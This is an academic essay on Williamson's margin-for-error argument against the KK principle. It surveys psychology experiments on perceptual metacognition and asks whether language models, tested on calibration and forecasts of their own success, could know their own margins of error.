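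Halpern's frames, in which agents are never unsure of their estimates, have this structure. So do the theories of Stalnaker and Greco, on which an observer can know exactly what state she is in. By Williamson's result, if her states differ at all within an orbit, every rotation, however small, must put her in a different state. She must then be able to know which of these states she is in, even though moving the hand by a thousandth of a degree would make no difference she could notice.

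He also shows that in his formal version of these theories, whenever an observer in normal conditions does not know something, she knows that she does not know it. One can weaken this result by letting normality come in degrees, so that it applies only in the most normal cases. But then an observer can never rule out that she knows, of everything she does not know, that she does not know it. Williamson objects that a reliable informant could tell her that there is something she does not know, and that she does not know that she does not know it.

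The defender's best reply is that an observer might know her verbal guess exactly, and nothing beyond what that guess supports, without knowing her total state. Her guess would then stay the same under tiny rotations, but by Williamson's result it could not stay the same under all small rotations without staying the same under all rotations. To avoid this, a guess of "three o'clock" must have sharp edges, so that at some exact position of the hand it changes to "one minute past". The edges would differ between observers, and for the same observer at different times. If she does not know where hers are, a frame can include a case in which both the hand and the edges have rotated slightly and she still says "three o'clock". Knowing what she said does not let her rule this case out, so constraint 5 holds and KK fails.

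### When the margin itself is uncertain

In *Uncertainty About Evidence*, Bjorndahl and Özgün (2019) build a clock frame for someone who is unsure how precise her perception is. The minute hand looks to her as if it is somewhere on the right-hand side of the dial. What this experience guarantees depends on where the hand actually is. If the hand is at 15 minutes, the experience guarantees that it is between 7.5 and 22.5, but if the hand is at 8, the same experience guarantees that it is between 4 and 19.

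They then distinguish what her evidence entails from what she knows. At 15 minutes, her evidence entails that the hand is not at 6. It does not entail that it entails this, because it leaves open that the hand is at 8, and at 8 her evidence would not rule out 6. Evidence entailment therefore behaves as knowledge does in Williamson's frames. But Bjorndahl and Özgün say that she knows only what follows from her evidence on every possible interpretation of it. She knows that the hand is somewhere between 0 and 30 minutes, and in every case compatible with her experience, this is all she knows about its position. KK holds for this kind of knowledge, and whenever she does not know something, she knows that she does not know it.

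In their second example, the precision of the experience varies independently of the hand. Suppose the hand is at 15 and her experience guarantees that it is between 10.5 and 19.5. Her evidence then entails that the hand is not at 10. But her evidence leaves open that the experience is slightly less precise and guarantees only that the hand is between 9 and 21, which would not rule out 10. The entailment fails to iterate even though the hand is in the same position in both cases, so uncertainty about the margin is enough to cause the failure.

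Whether KK holds in these examples therefore depends on which notion counts as knowledge. An externalist has a reason to prefer evidence entailment, because on Bjorndahl and Özgün's definition, someone whose experience is accurate to within a few seconds knows no more about the time than someone who can barely see the dial, as long as neither can tell how accurate the experience is. Yet people seem to learn a good deal through their senses before they find out how accurate their senses are. If that is right, ignorance of one's margin is a further source of KK failures, and a defender who appeals to such ignorance to block the chapter 5 argument may be strengthening the case against KK.

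Bjorndahl and Özgün also assume that the observer always knows which experience she is having. They compare her to someone reading a measuring device, who may not know how well it is calibrated but does know that the display shows 11.1. The assumption is reasonable for a digital display, but for a visual impression of a clock it requires the same exact self-knowledge that rejecting constraint 5 does.

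### Coins and chance

Goodman and Salow discuss an argument that uses chances instead of margins of error. It starts from an example by Cian Dorr, Goodman and John Hawthorne. Someone lays out a thousand fair coins in a row and flips them in order until one lands heads. Before he begins, a woman who knows these rules considers how many coins he will flip. The chance that he will reach the last one is so small that, unless scepticism about the future is true, she can know that he won't.

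There must then be a first coin that she knows he will not flip. Suppose it is the twelfth. She does not know that he will not flip the eleventh, but she knows that it will not land tails, because if it did, he would flip the twelfth. By KK, she knows that she knows this. According to a plausible principle about chance, if someone is going to flip a fair coin, nobody knows beforehand that it will not land tails. If she knows this principle, she can deduce that he will not flip the eleventh coin. That contradicts the assumption that the twelfth is the first coin she knows he will not flip.

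Williamson cannot use this argument, because he rejects the general idea behind the chance principle. He thinks people can know many separate things about the future, each with a small chance of being false, and deduce that all of them are true, even when the chance that they are all true is low.

The argument needs no margin for error, but it requires the woman to know the chance principle, just as the Magoo argument requires Magoo to know his margin. The chance principle may be easier to know, since it is a general claim about knowledge and she does not have to learn anything about her own abilities. But a defender of KK can still deny that she knows it.

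One way to do so is to say that only present chances matter. Before the flipping starts, the chance that the eleventh coin will land tails is 1 in 2,048, and perhaps she can know that it will not. If she watches the first ten coins land tails, the chance rises to one half and she loses this knowledge. On this view, nobody can know that a fair coin about to be flipped will not land tails, but someone may sometimes know it earlier.

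Goodman and Salow show that this reply fails if the woman waits outside and hears nothing. Suppose the first coin lands heads, so the flipping is over, and the twelfth is still the first coin she knows nobody will flip. She knows the eleventh will not land tails. She still knows this when the eleventh coin would have been due, since nothing relevant has happened in the meantime. By KK, she knows that she knows it. If she also knows that nobody can know that a coin about to be flipped will not land tails, she can deduce that nobody is about to flip the eleventh. She would have learned more about the outcome just by waiting, which Goodman and Salow compare to clairvoyance.

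They then build a model in which KK holds and people may ignore possibilities that are far less normal than others compatible with their evidence. Suppose that 1 in 1,024 is the smallest chance she may not ignore. If the first coin lands heads, she knows in advance that there will be no more than eleven flips. She cannot rule out any number from one to eleven, and if there were eleven, she would still know that there would not be a twelfth.

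In the model, the chance principle is true when the first coin lands heads, because for all she knows that coin will land tails. It is false if there are eleven flips, because she then knows beforehand that the eleventh coin will not land tails, even though someone will flip it. She cannot rule out eleven flips, so she does not know the principle. Stalnaker's objection to the known-margin premise has the same structure, since Magoo cannot rule out a tree at the very end of his range.

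The drawback is also similar. Suppose that eleven coins are flipped while she waits outside, and that the first ten land tails and the last lands heads. Just before the last flip, she does not know that anyone is about to flip the eleventh coin, but she does know that it will not land tails, even though it is fair. Goodman and Salow accept that this means giving up the idea that a proposition cannot be known if it has a substantial chance of being false. They keep the weaker claim that she cannot know how a coin will land if she knows it is about to be flipped. Someone who opened the door and told her about the ten tails would therefore destroy her knowledge that the next coin will not land tails, by giving her only accurate information.

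## What experiments show about people's knowledge of their own perceptual limits

Williamson can stipulate that Magoo has reflected on his eyesight and learned its limits. Whether real people know their own limits is an empirical question. Psychologists have studied several parts of it by measuring how fine a difference people can perceive, asking how confident they are in each judgement, and comparing their predictions about their own perception with their performance. If people turned out not to know their limits, a defender of KK could say that the known-margin premise is true of Magoo only because Williamson stipulates it.

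### What people can discriminate

A discrimination threshold is the smallest difference someone can detect with some chosen reliability. To measure one for height, an experimenter could show a volunteer two poles, ask her which is taller, and repeat this hundreds of times, varying the difference in height. She is nearly always right when the difference is large, but when it is tiny she is right only about half the time, as she would be by guessing. Researchers often take the threshold to be the difference at which she is right 75% of the time. A quicker method, the staircase, reduces the difference after correct answers and increases it after mistakes, so that most trials fall near the threshold.

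Thresholds are not sharp. When the gap is slightly below her threshold, the volunteer might be right 65% of the time while feeling that she is only guessing. That is better than chance but not reliable enough for knowledge, so her margin for error can be wider than the smallest gap that affects her answers. Comparing the heights of two poles is also easier than judging the height of one. Magoo might see at once which of two neighbouring trees is taller and still misjudge the height of each by 40 inches.

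The experimenter finds out the volunteer's threshold, which could be half an inch without her knowing it. To learn what she knows about her own performance, researchers have to ask her.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Experiments usually test people's knowledge of their own perceptual limits by having them rate their confidence after each judgement. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, uses six such datasets, all from tasks with two possible answers. In one, 20 people made 2,800 judgements each. In a typical trial, as described in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, a noisy striped patch tilted to the left or right appeared for a tenth of a second, and participants used a single scale to report the direction and their confidence, from 50% to 100%.

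Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to tell one's correct judgements from one's mistakes. It differs from calibration, which is how closely one's confidence matches one's accuracy. Suppose a volunteer is right 75% of the time, and reports 99% confidence whenever she is right and 98% whenever she is wrong. Her ratings perfectly separate her correct judgements from her mistakes, but they imply that she makes one mistake in 80 judgements, when she makes one in four.

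People also find it easier to tell their right answers from their wrong ones when the task is easy, so researchers often compare two numbers. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well someone tells the two kinds of stimulus apart, and is 0 for someone who is guessing. The second, meta-d′, is the d′ that would produce the person's confidence ratings if those ratings used all the information behind the answers. If meta-d′/d′ is 1, the ratings use all of that information. A ratio of 0.8 means they are only as informative as the ratings of an ideal judge whose d′ is four fifths of the person's. The ratio can exceed 1 if people have further information, for instance if they notice they pressed the wrong key.

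In Rahnev's largest dataset by number of trials, 70 people made 3,000 judgements each, and meta-d′ averaged 1.14, where about 0 would mean that confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Rahnev then altered the confidence ratings on 6% of the trials, lowering them by one point for correct answers and raising them by one point for mistakes. This reduced the average to 0.72, and all 16 other measures of metacognitive ability that he tested fell as well. But most of the measures had poor test–retest reliability, so a person's score on one occasion was a poor guide to their score on another. The data are much better evidence that people in general can sense their mistakes than that any particular person has a fixed ability to do so.

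### Predicting what one will notice

People are more easily wrong when they predict their own perception. They often fail to notice large changes in a scene (change blindness), and they tend to overestimate how well they would do. Barnas and Ward (2021), in *Meta-cognitive judgements of change detection predict change blindness*, tested whether people nevertheless know which changes are hard to spot. In the full version of the study, participants watched two versions of a scene alternate until they found the difference. Six or seven months later, they saw both versions again and rated how likely they would be to spot the change. They had been faster to find the changes they rated as easier, even after Barnas and Ward controlled for the size of each change and its distance from the centre of the picture.

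In a second experiment, a new group rated the same changes, and their ratings predicted the first group's times as well as the first group's own ratings had. So the participants seem to have known which changes are hard for people in general, but nothing more about their own vision. This is compatible with the known-margin premise, which does not say how Magoo learns his margin. He could learn it from facts about human eyesight. The overestimation is more worrying, because someone can rank the changes correctly by difficulty and still be too optimistic about all of them.

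People may also misjudge how their limits vary with the conditions. In *Change blindness blindness* (2007), participants missed more changes when they were not looking for them, especially in complex scenes, but they predicted equal success whether or not they were looking and regardless of the scene's complexity. Stressing the difference between the two tasks made their predictions more accurate. Later experiments found that people do expect complex scenes to need more deliberate monitoring, so researchers disagree about how deep the misunderstanding goes. The question matters for Williamson's argument because Magoo's bound must hold at every height the reasoning passes through, including heights at which his eyesight is better than usual.

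People do better when they judge an answer they have just given than when they predict what they would notice. In the experiments reported in *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection* (2017), observers detected about 75% of the changes on a display, and their confidence in their answers was generally well calibrated, although they were more confident on trials with a change than on trials without one and no more accurate. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but someone who has just looked at a display can draw on that experience, whereas someone making a prediction has only their beliefs about vision.

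### Ranges that miss the true value

Estimating a range is closer to what Magoo does at his window. Gonzalez, Svenson and colleagues (2022), in *Self-selected interval judgments compared to point judgments*, had 31 people lift each of 15 boxes three times. The boxes weighed from 114 grams to 3.8 kilograms. For each box, participants gave the lowest and highest weight it could reasonably have. They then narrowed the range in three steps, and the midpoint of the final range served as their best guess. These midpoints varied somewhat less than the single figures the same people gave on another day, but were not much more accurate.

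Some of the errors probably come from an illusion the researchers built into the task: the smaller of two equally heavy boxes feels heavier. Others may come from trouble estimating in grams rather than trouble judging weight by lifting, though Magoo could have the same trouble with inches. The researchers didn't ask for ranges with a stated probability, such as 90%, so we can't say exactly what share of the ranges should have contained the true weight. Gonzalez and colleagues describe earlier research which found that leaving the probability unstated reduces people's overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. People also tend to give very similar ranges when asked for different probabilities.

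When researchers ask people for 90% ranges, the share that contain the true answer can be far below 90%. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024), that share averaged between 30% and 35% across conditions. *The samplr package* reports that people's ranges are too narrow in sensory discrimination tasks as well as on general-knowledge questions.

How well calibrated people are depends heavily on how they are asked. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) summarises earlier research which found that people are overconfident in ranges they produce themselves, but well calibrated when they judge how likely a given range is to contain the answer. So the same person might offer "200 to 400 grams" as a 90% range, but give that range no more than a 50% chance of being right if someone else proposed it. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in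 Probability Distributions*, found something similar in three experiments on quantities such as commuting times and house prices. Participants knew that they lacked knowledge, but did not spread their probabilities widely enough to allow for it.

People certainly seem not to know how large their margins of error are, but it doesn't follow that the known-margin premise is false of them. Williamson's argument requires only a lower bound, and overconfident people set theirs lower than they could, so the bound they set is still true. If a woman thinks her estimates can be out by 100 grams when they are often out by 300, she is right that they can be out by at least 100.

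Underconfidence would be a bigger threat, because it could lead people to set the bound too high. Psychologists do find some underconfidence in perception. When people sort what they see into categories, they are right more often than they think. Someone who is sure that she could never tell two poles apart might do so quite reliably in the laboratory. She can guard against this by choosing a much smaller gap.

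### Feeling certain

In *Feelings of (un)Certainty and Margins for Error*, Dokic (2014) proposes that in normal conditions, feelings of certainty track the safety of perceptual beliefs, and feelings of uncertainty track their lack of safety. His main example is a task that the psychologist David Smith gave to people and animals, including rhesus monkeys. They had to classify a pattern on a screen as dense or sparse, or press a third key to skip to the next trial. Both people and monkeys used the third key well enough to reduce their errors, and the people said they pressed it when they felt unsure.

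A clearly dense pattern would still be dense with slightly fewer dots. Someone who believes that it is dense therefore has a margin for error, and on Dokic's account she will often feel certain. A pattern that is only just dense may also look dense to her, but so would a slightly thinner pattern that was sparse. Her belief is then true but unsafe, and she will normally not feel certain.

Dokic needs two mechanisms to explain how the feeling can differ when both patterns simply look dense. One classifies the patterns. The other monitors how well the first is working, perhaps by registering how stable its responses are or how blurred the image is. He claims only that people's beliefs are normally safe when they feel certain, so they may have safe beliefs without feeling certain. The experiments on confidence fit this claim as a tendency, though people also make some mistakes with great confidence.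 Dokic allows for this by saying that these feelings have the function of tracking safety but can still mislead.

If the feeling of certainty stopped at some exact density, a viewer could use it to tell apart two patterns that looked the same to her, but only if she knew exactly when she felt certain. Dokic thinks that such feelings are probably not luminous, so near the edge she could feel certain without being able to know that she did. He also suggests that, if Williamson is right about margins, a strong feeling of certainty should go with several iterations of knowledge, and a weaker one with fewer.

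Dokic's account does not require someone with such feelings to know a general principle about her margin of error. He says that feeling certain may just be feeling competent to do something, such as pressing the right key. A monkey that skips the hard patterns can, in a sense, know when it knows, even if it lacks the concept of knowledge. Without that concept, it could not know Williamson's premise, which is about what the agent knows.

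Peter Carruthers goes further, arguing that feelings of uncertainty come only from estimates of how likely things are, not from any appraisal of one's own thinking. *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty* replies that in self-reflecting humans these feelings vary in ways that the estimates do not. Even if the reply succeeds, someone can feel uncertain about one pattern without having a belief about all patterns.

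### From one shaky judgement to a general limit

Dokic borrows a distinction from the psychologist Asher Koriat between judgements about one's knowledge that rest on a feeling and those that rest on explicit reasoning from one's beliefs. The known-margin premise belongs with the second kind. If Magoo feels unsure whether the tree is 640 inches tall, that feeling is a good reason not to answer. But Williamson's premise also covers every other height on the way to the true one, and it requires a margin of some definite length, which a feeling of uncertainty doesn't supply.

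He might infer a principle from the feelings. Over the years he could notice that he is never sure about differences of an inch at that distance, and he could check some of his guesses with a tape measure. But like the woman who counted heads, he would learn from measuring only how far his guesses were from the truth, and the premise is not about that.

The experiments strongly support the claim that people can sense when a particular perceptual judgement is shaky. They do not show that people know a lower bound for a whole class of judgements, because volunteers were never asked for one. A direct test would have volunteers name a difference in height too small for them ever to detect reliably, and then compare their answers with their measured thresholds. The studies of forecasts and ranges suggest that many people would do badly if they had to give their exact threshold. Most would surely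 do well if they could name any difference they liked, since a millionth of an inch would be a correct answer. That is a good reason to credit people with knowing a lower bound on what they can see, but it rests on how easy the question is and not on experimental results.

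## What it would mean for a language model to know its margin

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and many current ones can also answer questions about images. Williamson and his critics write about people, so applying the known-margin premise to a language model extends their argument beyond what they propose. It also assumes, for the sake of argument, that a model can know things. What would a model have to know for Magoo's reasoning to apply to it?

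Like Magoo, a model can have a margin without knowing it. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes between information that a system contains, information that affects which conclusions it keeps when challenged, and information available to it when it assesses its own work. If engineers could calculate a model's margin from its internal states, the model would contain that information, but it might be no more able to use it than a person is to use their exact blood pressure. A model might even drop its least reliable estimates when challenged and still be unable to reason about how reliable they were. Magoo uses his margin as a premise, so a model in his position must be able to do the same.

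### Four abilities

Someone who claims that a model "knows its limits" could have any of four abilities in mind.

One ability is rating an answer the model has already given. In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), models had to keep or withdraw each answer and then choose whether to bet that it was correct. Another ability is forecasting success before an attempt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked for the forecast and the attempt separately. For short tasks it used only models that do not reason before answering, or switched the reasoning off, because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast. A model's results on the two abilities can differ. For 12 of the 20 models in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, judgements from before and after answering gave inconsistent indications of whether the model's self-reports were valid.

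A third ability is stating a bound for a class of the model's answers, such as "When I count several hundred people in a photograph, I cannot tell the number to within ten." The fourth is applying that bound to a particular answer, which requires the model to recognise that the answer belongs to the class and work out what follows.

Only the third and fourth abilities together match the known-margin premise. The conditionals in Magoo's reasoning come from the general bound, and he has to apply one of them in every round. A model could have either ability without the other. It might tell a user that it often miscounts crowds and then say that there are exactly 347 people in the picture. Or it might reason well with a bound that the user supplies but be unable to give one itself.

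Ratings and forecasts are not enough, because a 60% rating for the answer "350" doesn't settle which neighbouring numbers are too close to rule out. Some questions about single answers come closer to safety. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked models that had answered correctly with the help of a paragraph whether they could have done so without it. This question is about how easily the model could have failed, but only on one answer.

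### What the model has to tell apart

Magoo has a margin because he cannot tell nearby heights apart. The closest counterpart for a language model is telling apart nearby quantities in an image. In *CrowdCue*, Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to count people in photographs. Its counts were off by an average of about 9 for crowds of up to 50, 16 for crowds of 50 to 200, 53 for crowds of 200 to 500, and 449 for crowds of more than 1,000. The model could hardly be relied on to distinguish a crowd of 350 from one of 349.

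Models can also have trouble comparing quantities in text. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) asked small models which of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger. He estimated that Llama-3-8B needed a difference of about 20% to tell the quantities apart, and Mistral-7B about 53%.

But "three dozen" means 36 and could not easily have meant 35. Mahtani's objection to Williamson's derivation, about quantities that stay fixed across close cases, seems to apply here. The model's answer may still be unsafe, since the model could easily have picked the wrong expression. It would then have failed to work out what the words mean, rather than failed to notice that the world was slightly different.

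Discrimination could also mean telling a right answer from a close wrong one. Suppose a model is asked for the year of the Peace of Westphalia and answers 1648. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so it might easily have answered 1649, and the safety condition on knowledge could then prevent it from knowing the date. But the treaty's date is the same in every close case, so a model can have an error rate for historical dates without having a margin in Williamson's sense. Counting a crowd in a photograph is a better example, because somebody could easily have been standing just outside the frame, which would have changed the number.

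### Why one bound will not cover everything

A model's margin can vary with the topic and the wording. Llama-3-8B compared numbers written as digits almost perfectly but did no better than chance on durations and distances. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), even the scale models use to rate their confidence affects how informative their ratings are.

The margin also depends on the model. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models count objects in artificial pictures. The choice of model explained more of the variation in accuracy than the type of picture did, though replacing detailed objects with plain silhouettes also increased mistakes.

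In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Cacioli gave one model the same 3,000 trivia questions with its weights stored at two levels of numerical precision. The model's meta-d′/d′ ratio for arts and literature was the worst of any topic at the lower precision (0.61) and the best at the higher precision (1.54). The change came from the ratio, which is unstable when d′ is low. A simpler measure of how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones ranked the topics in the same order at both precisions.

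The principle "All my answers have a margin of at least ten" would therefore be false of almost any model, since some answers, such as comparisons of digits, need no such margin. A true principle has to cover a narrower class of answers, perhaps those that one version of a model gives when it counts a crowd of more than 150 people from a single photograph without other tools. The margin can vary a good deal within the class as long as it never falls below the bound.

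But a narrower class makes the bound harder to apply. The model must know which version it is and where its estimate came from, and it may also need to know roughly how large the crowd is. Farazi and colleagues group their photographs by the true number of people, so a model that cannot rule out a crowd of 520 does not know whether the average miss for crowds of 200 to 500 applies.

### Four ways to learn the bound

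A model could output a correct bound on its margin by luck, or because it would output that bound whatever the margin was. If knowledge requires safety, the model knows the bound only if it could not easily have accepted a false one. It must also be able to use the bound in its reasoning. How it could meet these conditions depends on where it gets the bound.

The simplest way for a language model to learn its margin is for someone to tell it, as the expert tells Magoo in Cohen's example. A developer could put the figure in the prompt, or a user could upload a test report. The model can then know its margin if the source is reliable about this version of the model and this kind of task.

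A model that accepts any figure it receives is in a weaker position. Farazi and colleagues gave their model an estimate from another counting program and told it to verify, adjust or override that estimate. For crowds of 200 to 500, the model's count was off by about 51 people on average. When a random number between 0 and 1,000 replaced the program's estimate, the average error rose to 91. The model was given counts, not margins of error. But if a model were as easily swayed by a random margin, it could know its margin from testimony only where bad information was rare.

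A model could also learn its margin from past results if a user showed it a few hundred of its earlier counts next to the true numbers. Agolli distinguishes this from bootstrapping, vouching for a method by appealing to its own disputed outputs. A model would be bootstrapping if it checked a count of 350 by counting again. Repeated counts would show how much its answers vary, but all of them could be 30 too low.

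Comparing the counts with the facts avoids this problem. The record can give the model knowledge of its margin if it is long enough, comes from the same version and covers similar photographs. The model can use the record without special insight into itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), an outside model given another model's record predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did.

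A model that read its own internal states would be more like a person who notices that her vision is blurred. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. The model must not infer the state from text it has already written, and it must represent the state as its own before or while reporting it.

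Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add that an introspective process must be more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He then knows from the reading that he has a fever, but not by introspection. A model could likewise know its margin without introspecting.

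A bigger problem is that an internal signal about one answer does not give the model a bound for a whole class of answers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the network represents how often a model does something across many situations. If so, an uncertainty signal could help a model rate its present count, but the model would need to remember or compare many such signals to reach a general bound.

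Finally, developers could train the model to state the bound. Lindsey points out that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard kind of language model, because it was trained to, without inspecting its architecture. A reliabilist could count this as knowledge, though it isn't introspection, if the training reliably produces true statements of this kind. For training to be reliable about margins, the same procedure would have to teach a less accurate model a wider bound. If it taught every model to say "ten", a model with a margin of ten would be right by luck.

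The bound must also still be true after the training. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour changes that behaviour, so the model may learn the margin it used to have. It may also learn something other than its margin. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that models trained to predict their accuracy partly learn to predict how consistent their answers are. Agolli adds that reliability acquired through training would not by itself show that a model possesses evidence. An internalist could therefore deny that the model knows the bound even when its statements are reliable.

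### Counting the people in a photograph

To adapt Cohen's clock example, suppose a model estimates that there are 350 people in a photograph, when there are actually 380. The model can tell just by looking that there are more than 150, and its prompt includes a reliable test report showing that its counts of such crowds are off by 53 people on average.

This figure describes the model's estimates, whereas Williamson's premise is about what the model knows, so the model needs a further argument to get from one to the other. With errors this large, it could easily have made the same estimate if there had been ten fewer people. So, by the safety condition on knowledge, it cannot know by looking that there are more than a given number of people if the true figure is within ten of that number. This argument may be in the model's training data, but whether the model can know the conclusion is as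 disputed as the argument. A defender of KK who follows Stalnaker would say that it cannot, because it cannot rule out an extreme case in which the conclusion is false.

Grant that the model does know this, and suppose first that the bound applies to anything it knows about the size of the crowd, whatever the source. One round of Magoo's reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The model knows that there are more than 150 people.
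2. It knows that if it knows there are more than 150, then there are more than 160.
3. By KK, it knows that it knows there are more than 150.
4. By closure, it knows that there are more than 160.

After 23 rounds, the model "knows" that there are more than 380 people, which is false. With a bound of one person, the reasoning would take 230 rounds. A language model could write all of them out, so this example relies less on idealised deduction than Magoo's, which takes 663 rounds.

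The unrestricted bound would be false if the prompt also included a turnstile log showing that exactly 380 people came in and nobody left. An unrestricted margin would likewise be false of Magoo if he had a tape measure.

Now suppose that the bound applies only to what the model knows from the photograph. Line 2 becomes "It knows that if it knows from the photograph alone that there are more than 150 people, then there are more than 160." For line 3, the model must also know that the photograph is its only source. That may be hard to establish, because a number in a caption or an earlier message could have influenced its estimate, as the random numbers did in Farazi and colleagues' experiment. If it knows this, it can still conclude that there are more than 160 people. But this conclusion rests partly on the test report and on deduction, so the restricted bound does not apply to it. The reasoning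 therefore stops after one round and does not refute KK.

The test report supports only the restricted bound, since the testers compared the model's visual counts with the true numbers and did not examine what it inferred from them. As with Ann's clock, though, safety may require a margin for the inferences too. An experimenter could investigate this by editing ten people out of the photograph and running the model on it many times, because its answers vary. If the model often gave the same estimate and made the same deductions, a conclusion that was true of the original crowd by a margin of fewer than ten people could easily have been false. To use the bound in every round, the model would have to know that the same was true for every crowd size it considered in its reasoning.

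## Tests of how well language models predict their own errors

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues published an early set of tests in *Language models (mostly) know what they know*. They distinguished a model's ratings of an answer it has just given from forecasts it makes before answering. Kadavath's group trained a predictor to make the forecasts, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026). Researchers still test both ratings and forecasts, now on much stronger models.

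### Calibration and ranking

A model's confidence, like a person's, can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. If it gives 70% confidence for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify the three wrong answers. If it instead gives 99% for the seven right answers and 95% for the three wrong ones, its confidence separates them perfectly but averages about 98%, well above its 70% accuracy.

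Researchers usually measure ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always states 70% scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the other model scores 1. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each group. The resulting error is 0 for the model that always states 70% and about 28 percentage points for the other.

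Real results can be almost as lopsided. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 and a calibration error of 7.6 points. A standard correction replaces each stated figure with the share of right answers among earlier answers in the same confidence group. It reduced the calibration error to 0.4 points, but the AUROC fell to 0.58. If most of a model's figures fall in one group, the correction makes those figures identical, so they no longer rank the answers. Training can have a similar effect. On one set of trivia questions in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it reduced the calibration error from 37 points to 15, but the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64.

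A model that always states 70% confidence, and is right 70% of the time, has a correct figure for its answers as a class. In that respect it is more like Magoo than a model that ranks its answers well is. But neither an error rate nor a rating of a single answer gives a margin of error.

### Forecasting success before an attempt

In December 2025, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut reported three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* The first used 1,140 short programming tasks and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The researchers showed each model a task, told it not to solve it, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. They also warned the model that failing later at a task it had expected to solve would be "a very costly mistake".

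Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning. Most ranked the tasks better than chance, giving higher forecasts to those they went on to solve. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to rank the tasks better, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine offers of programming contracts, one after another. It could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 for correct code or lose $1 for incorrect code. It gave a forecast and a decision each time, and saw the result of every contract it accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted everything would break even, and a perfect forecaster would accept half the contracts and make an average of 50 cents per offer.

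GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at ranking the tasks. Its ranking was already better than chance, so it avoided more failures than successes by declining the contracts it rated lowest. A model that accepts half the contracts and completes 70% of those makes 20 cents per offer.

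The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also made much more money with experience. But on the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. This could be rational, since eight results are a short record. Someone with good reason to expect 80% success at the start could reasonably still expect more than 50% after four failures in eight attempts. However, the prompt included an instruction to treat each failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence, so a model that kept its forecasts the same failed both to follow that instruction and to adjust to the evidence.

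Barkan and colleagues found that each model acted on its stated forecasts, quite consistently accepting contracts when its forecast was above some threshold and declining them when it was below. The models were also averse to risk, so a small drop in their forecasts could produce a large drop in the number of contracts they accepted.

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks that involved fixing problems in real software. A model could use up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a test, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with a task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

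The Sonnet models' ranking improved at first and then fell below its starting level. They quickly became confident about the tasks they would solve, and more slowly about the tasks they would fail. Several of them ranked the tasks much better once they had submitted their work and been prompted to reflect on it. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked the tasks significantly better in their final estimates than in their first. Models that reason before they answer did no better than the others.

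These experiments covered models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues gave smaller models a simpler test. Before attempting a maths or science problem, a model had to choose whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. The researchers then checked the choice against five attempts by the same model. Before any special training, the Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters made the same choice for nearly every problem, so the researchers could not calculate one measure of how well the models distinguished problems they could solve from those they couldn't.

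Yang and colleagues also found a case in which the overall rate was about right but the individual choices were poor. After one kind of training, a Qwen3 model chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems and was able to solve 81.8% of them. But only 79.0% of its choices were correct, fewer than if it had chosen to solve every problem.

### Rating an answer

Models tend to do better when they rate an answer they have just given. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, the stated confidence of four models had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.85. For three of the four, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence ranked the answers better than checking how often ten answers to the same question agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a calibration error of only 2.5 points.

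ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some questions were about physical situations or calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models gave an answer and the probability that it was correct. The researchers scored them by the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875, and lower is better.

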